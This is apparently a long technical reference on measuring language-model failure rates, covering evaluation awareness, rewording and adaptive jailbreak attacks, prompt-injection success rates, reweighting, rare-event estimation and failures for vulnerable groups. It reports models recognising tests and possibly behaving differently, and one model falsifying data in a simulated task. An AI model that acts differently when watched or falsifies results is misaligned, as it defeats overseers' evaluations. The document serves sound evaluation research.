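GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

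Recognition matters if the model behaves differently because of it. Let a be the share of responses in which the model recognises a test (or thinks it does). The measured failure rate is then

a · p_aware + (1 − a) · p_unaware

where p_aware and p_unaware are the failure rates with and without recognition. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it thinks it's in a test and 4% of the time otherwise. A test that it always recognises gives a rate of 1%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate is about 3.9%.

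The bias can lower or raise the measured failure rate. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because there seem to be no real consequences.

A detection rate near 100% doesn't prove that a model answered differently because it noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a conversation is a test doesn't reveal whether it noticed while answering the original prompt. On AIME, GPT-5.2 classified almost all conversations as tests when asked, but its original reasoning considered grading or oversight in only 1.5% of them. Recognising a mathematics exam also gives a model no reason to answer incorrectly.

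Studies of whether awareness of a test changes models' behaviour have had mixed results. The same paper describes earlier experiments that altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. The effects on safety varied in size and direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied behaviour in depth in only one model.

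A model that doesn't mention a test in its written reasoning may still have detected it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In each model, they found an internal signal that separated test prompts from WildChat conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of the responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

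Testers can set aside responses that mention a test, but this doesn't exclude cases where the model suspects a test without saying so. OpenAI tried this with its replay of internal coding tasks. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks. Stated awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement, but unstated awareness still could.

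Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

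The table doesn't include the Challenging Prompts set. Those prompts come from real users and may be much harder to recognise, so the detection rates in the table can't explain why forecasts based on that set were poor.

### The same request in different words

A curated set usually contains one version of each request, although people could ask for the same thing in many ways. Yuan and colleagues used two different wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request began with "Tell me how to".

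*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 370 harmful requests and five older models. Each request appeared in its original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical form. The table shows how often the models gave answers that were both harmful and useful, with averages calculated from the study's rates for each wording.

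| Model | Original wording | Average of the five wordings | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the failure rate rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 when they counted a request as a failure if any of its five wordings drew an unsafe response, though their figures for GPT-4o give 2.3. No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. Chance doesn't explain the increase, at least for the two models they checked. When they sent each request five times in its original wording, with the randomness in the models' output set as low as possible, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe.

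The second-to-last column gives the average failure rate across the five wordings, which is the rate if each person sends one of them, chosen at random. For three of the models, this average is lower than the rate for the original wording. The last column gives the rate for someone who tries all five. Testing only the original wording therefore understates the failure rate for people who keep trying, but not always for people who ask once.

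Neither column is a failure rate for real users, because nobody knows how often people use each wording. Zhou and colleagues stress that their five versions aren't a sample from any defined population, and three of the four rewrites used the same Chinese translation software. Some rewrites also changed the request. The grader judged that the indirect versions kept the original intent only 82% of the time, which may partly explain why they often looked safer.

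Rewording can also make models refuse harmless requests. Between 6% and 18% of 250 safe prompts, depending on the model, were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one rewording.

### Attackers who adapt

Anyone can send five prepared wordings in turn. An adaptive attacker goes further and writes each prompt after reading the model's last response. The probability that the attacker sends prompt x at step t is

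A(x | x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

where A is the attacker's strategy, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the earlier prompts, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the model's responses. Those responses come from the model under test, so changing the model changes the prompts. If a developer trains the model to refuse requests disguised as fiction, an attacker who runs into those refusals will try something else. A reference distribution has to stay the same whichever model the tester puts in front of it, and this one can't.

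Averaging over all attackers doesn't solve the problem, because the tester would need to know how many there are, how skilled they are and when they give up. All of this can change when someone publishes a new method or the developer blocks an old one. Jailbreaks that people copy from the internet are easier to account for, because a tester can count them in the logs like any other prompts.

A tester can hold the attacker fixed instead of the prompts. The claim then covers a particular attack method, goal and number of attempts. In OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes with n.

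A claim about how often attacks succeed is incomplete without the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's prompt injections, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The rate at 15 attempts doesn't determine the rate at 150. If every attempt on Astra has the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 150 attempts is about 59%. If attacks always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, it stays at 8.5%.

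The claim also has to specify which safeguards were active. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the live service, while Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The two tests therefore covered different systems as well as different attacks.

What a test shows also depends on whether the model trained on similar attacks. OpenAI's prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 came from the same data as its training examples, and the company says they don't show how well the model resists new attacks. OpenAI took half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak set from an attacker it had kept out of training. Results on that set support a broader claim, but only about attackers similar to the ones OpenAI tried.

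A successful attack proves that a failure is possible under the tested conditions, however unusual the prompt. Not finding a successful attack is much weaker evidence that the model won't fail, because a different attacker, or the same one with more time, might have found one.

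## Correcting for a mismatched sample and for very rare failures

No source of queries matches the reference distribution exactly. A public corpus may contain too much fiction, and a generator may write too few questions about class schedules. A tester who knows how the proportions differ can often correct the failure rate with simple arithmetic, much as pollsters correct a survey that reached too few young people. But the correction can't make up for kinds of queries that nobody sampled, and very rare failures require other methods.

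### Reweighting by kind of query

The tester first divides queries into non-overlapping kinds, called strata, and measures the failure rate in each. The overall estimate is

estimate = Σ Wₖ · rₖ

where Wₖ is stratum k's share of the reference distribution and rₖ is the share of sampled responses in that stratum that fail.

In a made-up example, a tester has 10,000 queries of two kinds, A and B. Kind B makes up 40% of real use but only 10% of the sample, and the model fails on it ten times as often as on kind A.

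| | Kind A | Kind B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries in the sample | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Failure rate in the sample | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Share of use | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Contribution to the corrected rate | 0.06% | 0.40% | 0.46% |

The raw rate of 0.19% is less than half the corrected rate of 0.46%.

The tester can get the same answer by giving each query an importance weight, which is its kind's share of use divided by that kind's share of the sample. Each A query gets a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67, and each B query gets 40/10, or 4. The weights of the 19 failures add up to 46, and 46 out of 10,000 is 0.46%.

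Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because 1,000 B queries now have to stand in for 4,000. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 20,000, so the effective sample size is 5,000. The tester's 10,000 queries give about as much information as 5,000 drawn in the right proportions.

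This formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide. In this example it overstates the precision, because the queries with large weights also fail most often. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.13 percentage points, the same as about 2,800 correctly proportioned queries would give. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.7%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only ten failures in kind B.

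### Oversampling on purpose

A tester who controls the sampling can use the same arithmetic to make a test more efficient. In the first example, harmful requests were 0.1% of traffic but caused more than four-fifths of the failures. Nearly all the queries in a random sample of that traffic would be other kinds of requests.

For a given number of queries, the estimate is most precise when the tester samples each stratum in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For rare failures, that standard deviation is roughly the square root of the failure rate. In the example, harmful requests would make up about 8% of the test instead of 0.1%, sensitive queries would also make up about 8%, and ordinary queries would still make up 83%. The tester would need about an eighth as many queries as with random sampling to reach the same precision.

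The tester needs a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand, which a small pilot test can provide. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, if the tester has the wrong figure for the share of use made up of harmful requests, the estimate will be biased no matter how many of those requests the tester runs.

For future deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards conversations where misalignment is more likely, then correcting for the skew. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for failure-prone inputs. Its method starts from a specified distribution over the parameters that define each input, repeatedly shifts sampling towards parameter values where the model fails, and uses importance weights to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution.

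Such a search can almost stop sampling a common input. If that input then turns up once and the model fails on it, its very large weight can dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* guards against this by mixing the original distribution back in. For example, if 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

When the reference distribution is a formula, a tester can calculate a weight for each query by dividing its probability in that distribution by its probability in the sample. Nobody knows the probability that a ChatGPT user will type a particular paragraph, so when the reference distribution is real use, testers usually have to assign one weight to each kind of query.

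### What weighting cannot repair

A kind of query that is absent from the sample has no failures to multiply, so no weight can bring it back. If a share m of use is missing, the overall rate could be anywhere between

(1 − m) · R_covered and (1 − m) · R_covered + m

because the missing queries could fail never or always. Suppose the two kinds in the earlier example cover only 95% of use. The overall rate is then somewhere between 0.44% and 5.44%. The gap of 5 percentage points is more than ten times the estimate itself.

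Few testers would believe that a model fails on every missing query. If they can defend a ceiling of 2% for the missing part, the range shrinks to between 0.44% and 0.54%. But that ceiling is an assumption that needs a reason. It is weak to argue that the missing queries are probably like the others if they are missing because they involve file attachments or because users asked the company not to keep them. For a target of one failure in 100,000, even if only 0.1% of use is missing, the overall rate could be 100 times the target if the model failed on all of it.

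Weighting also assumes that the queries sampled within each stratum resemble those in real use. For example, the 1,000 B queries might consist of 800 short questions with four failures and 200 long conversations with six. If long conversations make up half of kind B in real use, its failure rate there is 1.75%, not 1%. The overall rate is then 0.76%, so the estimate of 0.46% is about two-fifths too low, even though the tester used the correct shares of A and B.

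Topics are a natural way to define strata, but questions within a topic still vary a lot. Kucia and Gawlik studied a university chatbot and found that controlling for topic did not close the gap between generated and real questions. Rewording a single request can also change its failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

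Splitting the strata further, by length or phrasing as well as topic, reduces this problem, but some of the new strata will contain few queries or none, and one failure with a large weight can then swing the result. A tester can check for this by dividing the queries in two or three reasonable ways and comparing the corrected rates. If the rates differ a lot, the margin of error understates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of strata.

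### When the shares themselves are uncertain

So far the shares of use have been exact, but a tester usually estimates them from a limited log or guesses them. One way to handle this uncertainty is to give each share as a range and calculate the resulting range of failure rates. In the two-kind example, the failure rate is 0.1% plus 0.9% times B's share. If B could be anywhere from 30% to 50% of use, the corrected rate is between 0.37% and 0.55%. This range does not account for sampling error in the failure rates measured for each kind.

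Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, describe a way to get such a range from a log. If mₖ of M logged queries belong to kind k, its expected share lies between

mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

Here s acts as a count of imaginary queries added to the log. The lower end of the range comes from assuming that none of them belong to kind k, and the upper end from assuming that all of them do. With s = 2, a kind that never appears in a log of 1,000 queries gets a range of 0% to 0.2%, so its absence from the log isn't treated as proof that nobody ever asks such queries.

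These ranges can look more precise than they are. If 20 of 100 logged queries belong to a kind, the formula with s = 2 gives 19.6% to 21.6%, but sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points in either direction. The formula covers doubt about what to believe before seeing the log, but not the chance that the log is unrepresentative by chance or that its users differ from the ones the claim is about.

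Tunctürk and colleagues didn't have a log to try it on. In their case study, three AI models read each saved web page from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the substance's official hazard statements, and the system kept the statements that a majority reported. The study divided substances into those with one hazard statement and those with several, and assumed that the first group would make up 20% of use.

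With that share fixed, the estimated failure rate of the three-model system ran from 3.6% to 6.2%, a range of 2.6 percentage points. Letting the share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points, from about 2.9% to 6.7%. Most of that width came from limited evidence about the models, so more testing would help this team more than a better usage log. The opposite could easily be true for a model whose failure rates differ more between strata.

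The study also shows the risk of counting repeated runs as separate evidence. Tunctürk and colleagues sent each of nine substances to each of the three models ten times, and 267 of the 270 calls were usable. Ten runs on acetone provide much more information about acetone than about other chemicals, so they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted each substance only once, the system's range widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%.

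Ranges are useful when no log exists, because an expert who can't justify a single number may still be able to justify an upper and lower limit. This is part of why Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow intervals for prior beliefs in HIP-LLM.

### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

A test can find no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero. If the true rate is R, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for R gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 responses, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the tester needs about three million responses without a failure.

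The limit is higher for a mismatched sample. If the model had never failed on the 9,000 A queries and 1,000 B queries, all the undetected failures could be in kind B. B's failure rate could be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3%, and since B is 40% of use, the overall rate could be as high as 0.12%. That is four times the limit for a sample in the right proportions. Using the effective sample size of 5,000 in the rule of three would give 0.06%, which is too low. A safe limit is 3/n multiplied by the largest weight.

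An open-ended search for new kinds of failure needs more evidence than this, because someone has to notice the failure and recognise it as a pattern. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, for example, had a detection threshold of 0.00286%, the 3 in 100,000 mentioned earlier. For a sample of 700,000, the rule of three would give 0.00043%, nearly seven times lower.

Williams and colleagues derived the higher threshold from three assumptions:

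- The audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
- There are at most 10 new kinds of misbehaviour to find.
- The chance of missing any kind above the threshold should be at most 5% in total, which allows 0.5% for each of the 10 kinds.

The threshold is the rate at which a behaviour has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. At that rate, the expected number of cases is 20, and 20 out of 700,000 is 0.00286%. This calculation assumes that the sampled responses are independent.

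The threshold depends much more on how reliably the audit detects new kinds than on how many we assume there are. Allowing for 100 new kinds would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%. If the audit detected only half the cases and still required ten detections, the threshold would double. A larger sample wouldn't help if the audit couldn't detect a subtle behaviour at all.

ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a behaviour just below OpenAI's threshold would still occur about 70,000 times a day.

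### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. Three influential methods take their queries from different sources, and each method's source limits what can be inferred from its results about real use.

Jones and colleagues use a small sample of queries to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger sample. Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, so a test can be informative even if the model never misbehaves in it.

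The method ranks the queries by elicitation probability and looks at how the top values grow as the sample gets larger. It converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

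For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the top 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the top 1 in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have seen no elicitation probability above about 1 in 10,000, but would have good reason to worry about a larger release.

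In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest, were too low 72% of the time.

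The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the chance of at least one harmful response across a whole deployment, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. Forecasts this accurate are useful when an estimate might otherwise be wrong by a factor of thousands, but they are much too coarse to check a target such as 5 per 100,000.

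Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that can be calculated quickly without generating many responses. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The probabilities in this test were larger, which makes them easier to forecast.

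The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in these experiments because the same instruction produced both. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest using past traffic or a small beta test to get suitable queries, and note that this won't account for attackers who adapt.

To convert a forecast for 90,000 attempts to get a chemical recipe into a length of time, we also need to know how often people make such attempts. If they make up 1 in 10,000 queries, 90,000 attempts correspond to 900 million queries, which a large service might receive in a day. If they make up 1 in 100, the same number of attempts corresponds to 9 million queries, which the service might receive in minutes.

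### Working from a formula for the inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define their own input distributions, so they don't need to know which queries people send. They study eight distributions over short sequences of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. One produces random hexadecimal characters. Another produces "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. They sample each position independently, so most of the inputs are gibberish.

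The models had only one, two or four layers and always output the most likely next token, so each input either always produced a given token or never did, as with the ordinary software described at the start of this reference. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens that appeared with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured these probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, random sampling would usually find no cases.

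Two methods have been compared for estimating how often a model produces a rare target token. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a new distribution that favours the target, then weights each input by how likely it was under the original distribution relative to the new one. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to it, and estimates how often that activity would become extreme enough to produce the target. This method doesn't require finding an input that produces the target.

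Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in this setting. Both beat random sampling, although the simplest form of activation extrapolation barely did. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding inputs that trigger the failure, which may be impossible for some failures.

Wu and Hilton reported accuracy after adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because many estimates were exactly zero and the chosen measure of error can't handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a tester wouldn't have those true probabilities in practice. They used a measure that tolerates zeros instead, and found that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate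 it. The true values were also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a 1-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Wu and Hilton could calculate every importance weight exactly because they had a formula for their input distribution, but no such formula exists for real use. They suggest using the output of a generative model as the input distribution, and a blog post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about the work says the activation methods could already handle this unchanged. The inputs would then look more like real queries, but the estimate would apply to the generator's mix of inputs and have all the problems of synthetic prompts.

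### Estimating rare responses to one query

Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model gives a harmful response to it. They first showed that testing only one response per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

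Generating 10,000 responses to every query is expensive, so the method uses an unsafe version of the model. Angell and colleagues make this version by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, a technique called activation steering. They sample responses from the unsafe version and give each one the weight

w = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

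The average of these weights, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Across five small open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. It also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and making things up, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions. Angell and colleagues could check only the more common failures against ordinary sampling, because 10,000 responses contain on average one case of a 1-in-10,000 failure. Estimates far below that, such as the 1 in 8 million for the xenophobia request, have no direct confirmation.

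The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call the main danger under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If the unsafe version rarely produces one of the original's more likely harmful answers, most samples will miss that answer and give an estimate that is too low, while the few samples that include it will give it a huge weight. The same problem arises when a kind of query is missing, but here the missing items are responses.

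Later methods are more efficient. Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the rare event while limiting how far it drifts from the original. They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with events as rare as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently. For one set of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Each of these events was the presence of particular tokens, which is easier to check than whether an answer is dangerous.

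Pernice and Aranguri, in a blog post from May 2026, blend a model with a version that no longer refuses requests, measure how often the blends comply, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. On one small model, this needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to identify which requests the model would sometimes answer. Liu and colleagues instead sample many responses from the original model, pausing partway to make extra copies of the promising ones and drop some of the others. They weight the responses to compensate, so misjudging which partial responses are promising makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it.

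These later experiments all estimate probabilities for fixed prompts. Most of the methods also need access to the model's internals or its exact output probabilities, so outsiders usually can't apply them to a closed commercial model.

### Adding the missing frequencies

The three approaches answer different questions, and their headline numbers aren't comparable.

| | Where the queries come from | What the estimate covers | Main result |
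|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A model writes them from one instruction, and the test and deployment mixes are the same | The worst query, or any failure, in a larger sample | Worst query within a factor of ten 72% of the time, from up to 1,000 queries |
| Wu and Hilton | A formula draws each token independently | The share of inputs that produce one token | Better than random sampling for rates of 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, with 65,536 model calls |
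| Angell and colleagues | A fixed list of harmful or leading prompts | The chance of a bad response to each prompt | Rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses |

In the earlier formula for the failure rate, R = Σ D(x, s) · p(x, s), Angell and colleagues estimate p more efficiently. Wu and Hilton choose a D they can write down, and Jones and colleagues assume they already have a sample from the right D. None of them measures how often people send each kind of query.

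Angell and colleagues try to estimate risk across a whole deployment from single queries. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and found the prediction reliable. But both parts came from the same collection, so the test shows only that the method can predict risk for similar requests. The paper leaves modelling ordinary users and estimating failure rates over their queries to future work.

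A developer with logs could combine these tools by sorting its traffic into strata, drawing a random sample of real queries from each, and using a rare-response method where failures are too rare to count. This gives an average elicitation probability for each stratum, which the developer then multiplies by that stratum's share of use.

The overall failure rate depends as much on the share of queries that are risky as on the probability that the model fails on them. Say a developer finds that its model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 requests about explosives. If those requests are 1 in 100,000 of all queries, a service with a billion queries a day will give one dangerous answer a day. If they are 1 in 1,000, it will give 100. The developer can find out which is true by carefully counting the requests in its logs, but not by improving how it samples responses.

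## Estimating rates for separate groups of users

A model can have a low overall failure rate while one group of users meets failures far more often than everyone else. Splitting the rate by group shows how:

R = Σ a_g · R_g

Here a_g is the share of all queries that come from group g, and R_g is the model's failure rate on that group's queries. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting kinds of query, except that the strata are groups of users.

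Suppose 1% of queries come from a group for which the model fails once in 1,000 queries, while for everyone else it fails once in 100,000. Out of 10 million queries, the group sends 100,000 and gets 100 failures. Everyone else sends 9.9 million and gets 99. The overall rate is about 2 per 100,000, but the group's rate is 50 times that, and the group gets half of all failures. If the group's rate doubled, the overall rate would rise only from 2 to 3 per 100,000, which a developer could easily attribute to noise.

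### Two reasons for the differences

A group's failure rate has the same form as the overall rate:

R_g = Σ D_g(x, s) · p_g(x, s)

For a group g of users, D_g is the mix of queries and conditions, and p_g is the chance that a response fails by a standard that suits the group. Zhao points out that one user of a program may often send inputs that trigger a fault while another rarely does, and that users may also need different things from the program.

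People who write in Yoruba send different queries from people who write in English, so D_g differs between the two groups. A strict diet plan may suit most adults but harm someone with an eating disorder, so p_g can differ between groups even when they receive the same answer. A tester can correct for a different mix of queries by reweighting, but if the grader doesn't know who asked, reweighting can't reveal that an answer was dangerous for that person.

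### The same answer for different people

Kempermann and colleagues measured how much the grader's knowledge matters. Their 48 questions about health and money contained no personal details. They recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported experience in healthcare or financial advice. These recruits invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several risks at once, such as little money, chronic illness and isolation. The team kept three profiles for each combination of vulnerability level and theme, 72 in all.

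GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 then scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once given a client's profile. The table shows approximate average scores.

| Client's vulnerability | Grader without the profile | Grader with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, 5 for money |
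| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe, so answers that looked fine for a generic user looked risky for the most vulnerable clients.

Real users might close this gap by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme to rank the 14 facts by how likely they were to mention them, and ten professionals per theme to rank them by relevance to safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. Adding as many as five facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what a grader without the profile would give. People seem willing to mention mostly the right facts, but the models didn't use them enough.

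Nobody checked o3's scores against those of human experts, and a grader that reads about a poor, sick client might mark any answer down. But it didn't penalise every profile, and scores for financial advice rose when the client had low vulnerability. The scores also aren't failure rates, because an average of 3 could mean that every answer scored 3, or that half scored 1 and half scored 5. To get R_g, a tester would have to choose a cut-off and count the answers below it.

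Children are a clearer case of the same problem. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, judged 13 models' answers to 500 questions by whether they suited a child aged 7 to 11. With no sign that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5. When an instruction stated the age range, every model scored above 3.8. Hints in the question, such as a mention of a school friend, produced about half of the improvement. The models could often write a suitable answer but lacked the information that one was needed.

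### Frequent and occasional users

How often people use a chatbot is related to what they use it for. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 people who appeared to be new to Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled roughly 250 people for each number of active days so that the far more numerous occasional users would not dominate the sample. Professional writing made up 2.4% of conversations for people active on at least 26 days and 1.0% for those active on ten days or fewer. Shopping made up 0.9% of conversations for the more active group and 1.7% for the less active group.

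The most active users also appeared to complete more of their tasks, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 7.5 for gathering information. This is weak evidence that Copilot failed occasional users more often, because two human annotators agreed on whether a task was complete only 62% of the time.

Frequent users differed from other users from the start, and individual users changed little. Over the six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of Copilot tasks to 49.2%, mainly because new users had different habits. If each group's failure rate is similarly stable, a developer could keep an overall estimate current by updating each group's share of traffic more often than its failure rate.

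Users also form habits in how they word requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that their phrasing settled within a handful of conversations. Because wording can change the chance of failure, someone whose usual phrasing triggers a failure may keep running into it, even if the average user never does. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made people experiment again, so a new release may change these habits just when a developer is relying on them for a forecast.

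### How small a vulnerable group can be

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column of the table shows how many messages with these signs a random sample would contain on average.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Messages in a sample of 100,000 |
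|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 10 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 50 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 30 |

For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A random sample of 100,000 messages is large enough for a useful overall failure rate, but it would include only about 50 messages from suicidal users. If none of those 50 led to a failure, we could conclude only that the failure rate for this group is probably below 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such messages with no failures, and so a random sample of about 600,000. For psychosis or mania, the random sample would need to be 3 million messages.

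OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. More than a year later, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) still cites the figure of 0.15% for suicidal users.

A developer can collect only difficult conversations, but the failure rate on those conversations is not the failure rate for the group. On a hard mental health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update cut unsafe responses from 72.7% to 7.4%. For real traffic, OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in undesired responses to challenging mental health conversations, but did not give the rate before or after.

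Other sources also contain few messages about suicide or self-harm. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in the health benchmarks it examined, 0.39% of the total, and only nine of them were in conversational tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and reports that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of such disclosures. With only 69 messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. The range should be even wider, because several messages can come from one person.

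### Measurements by language

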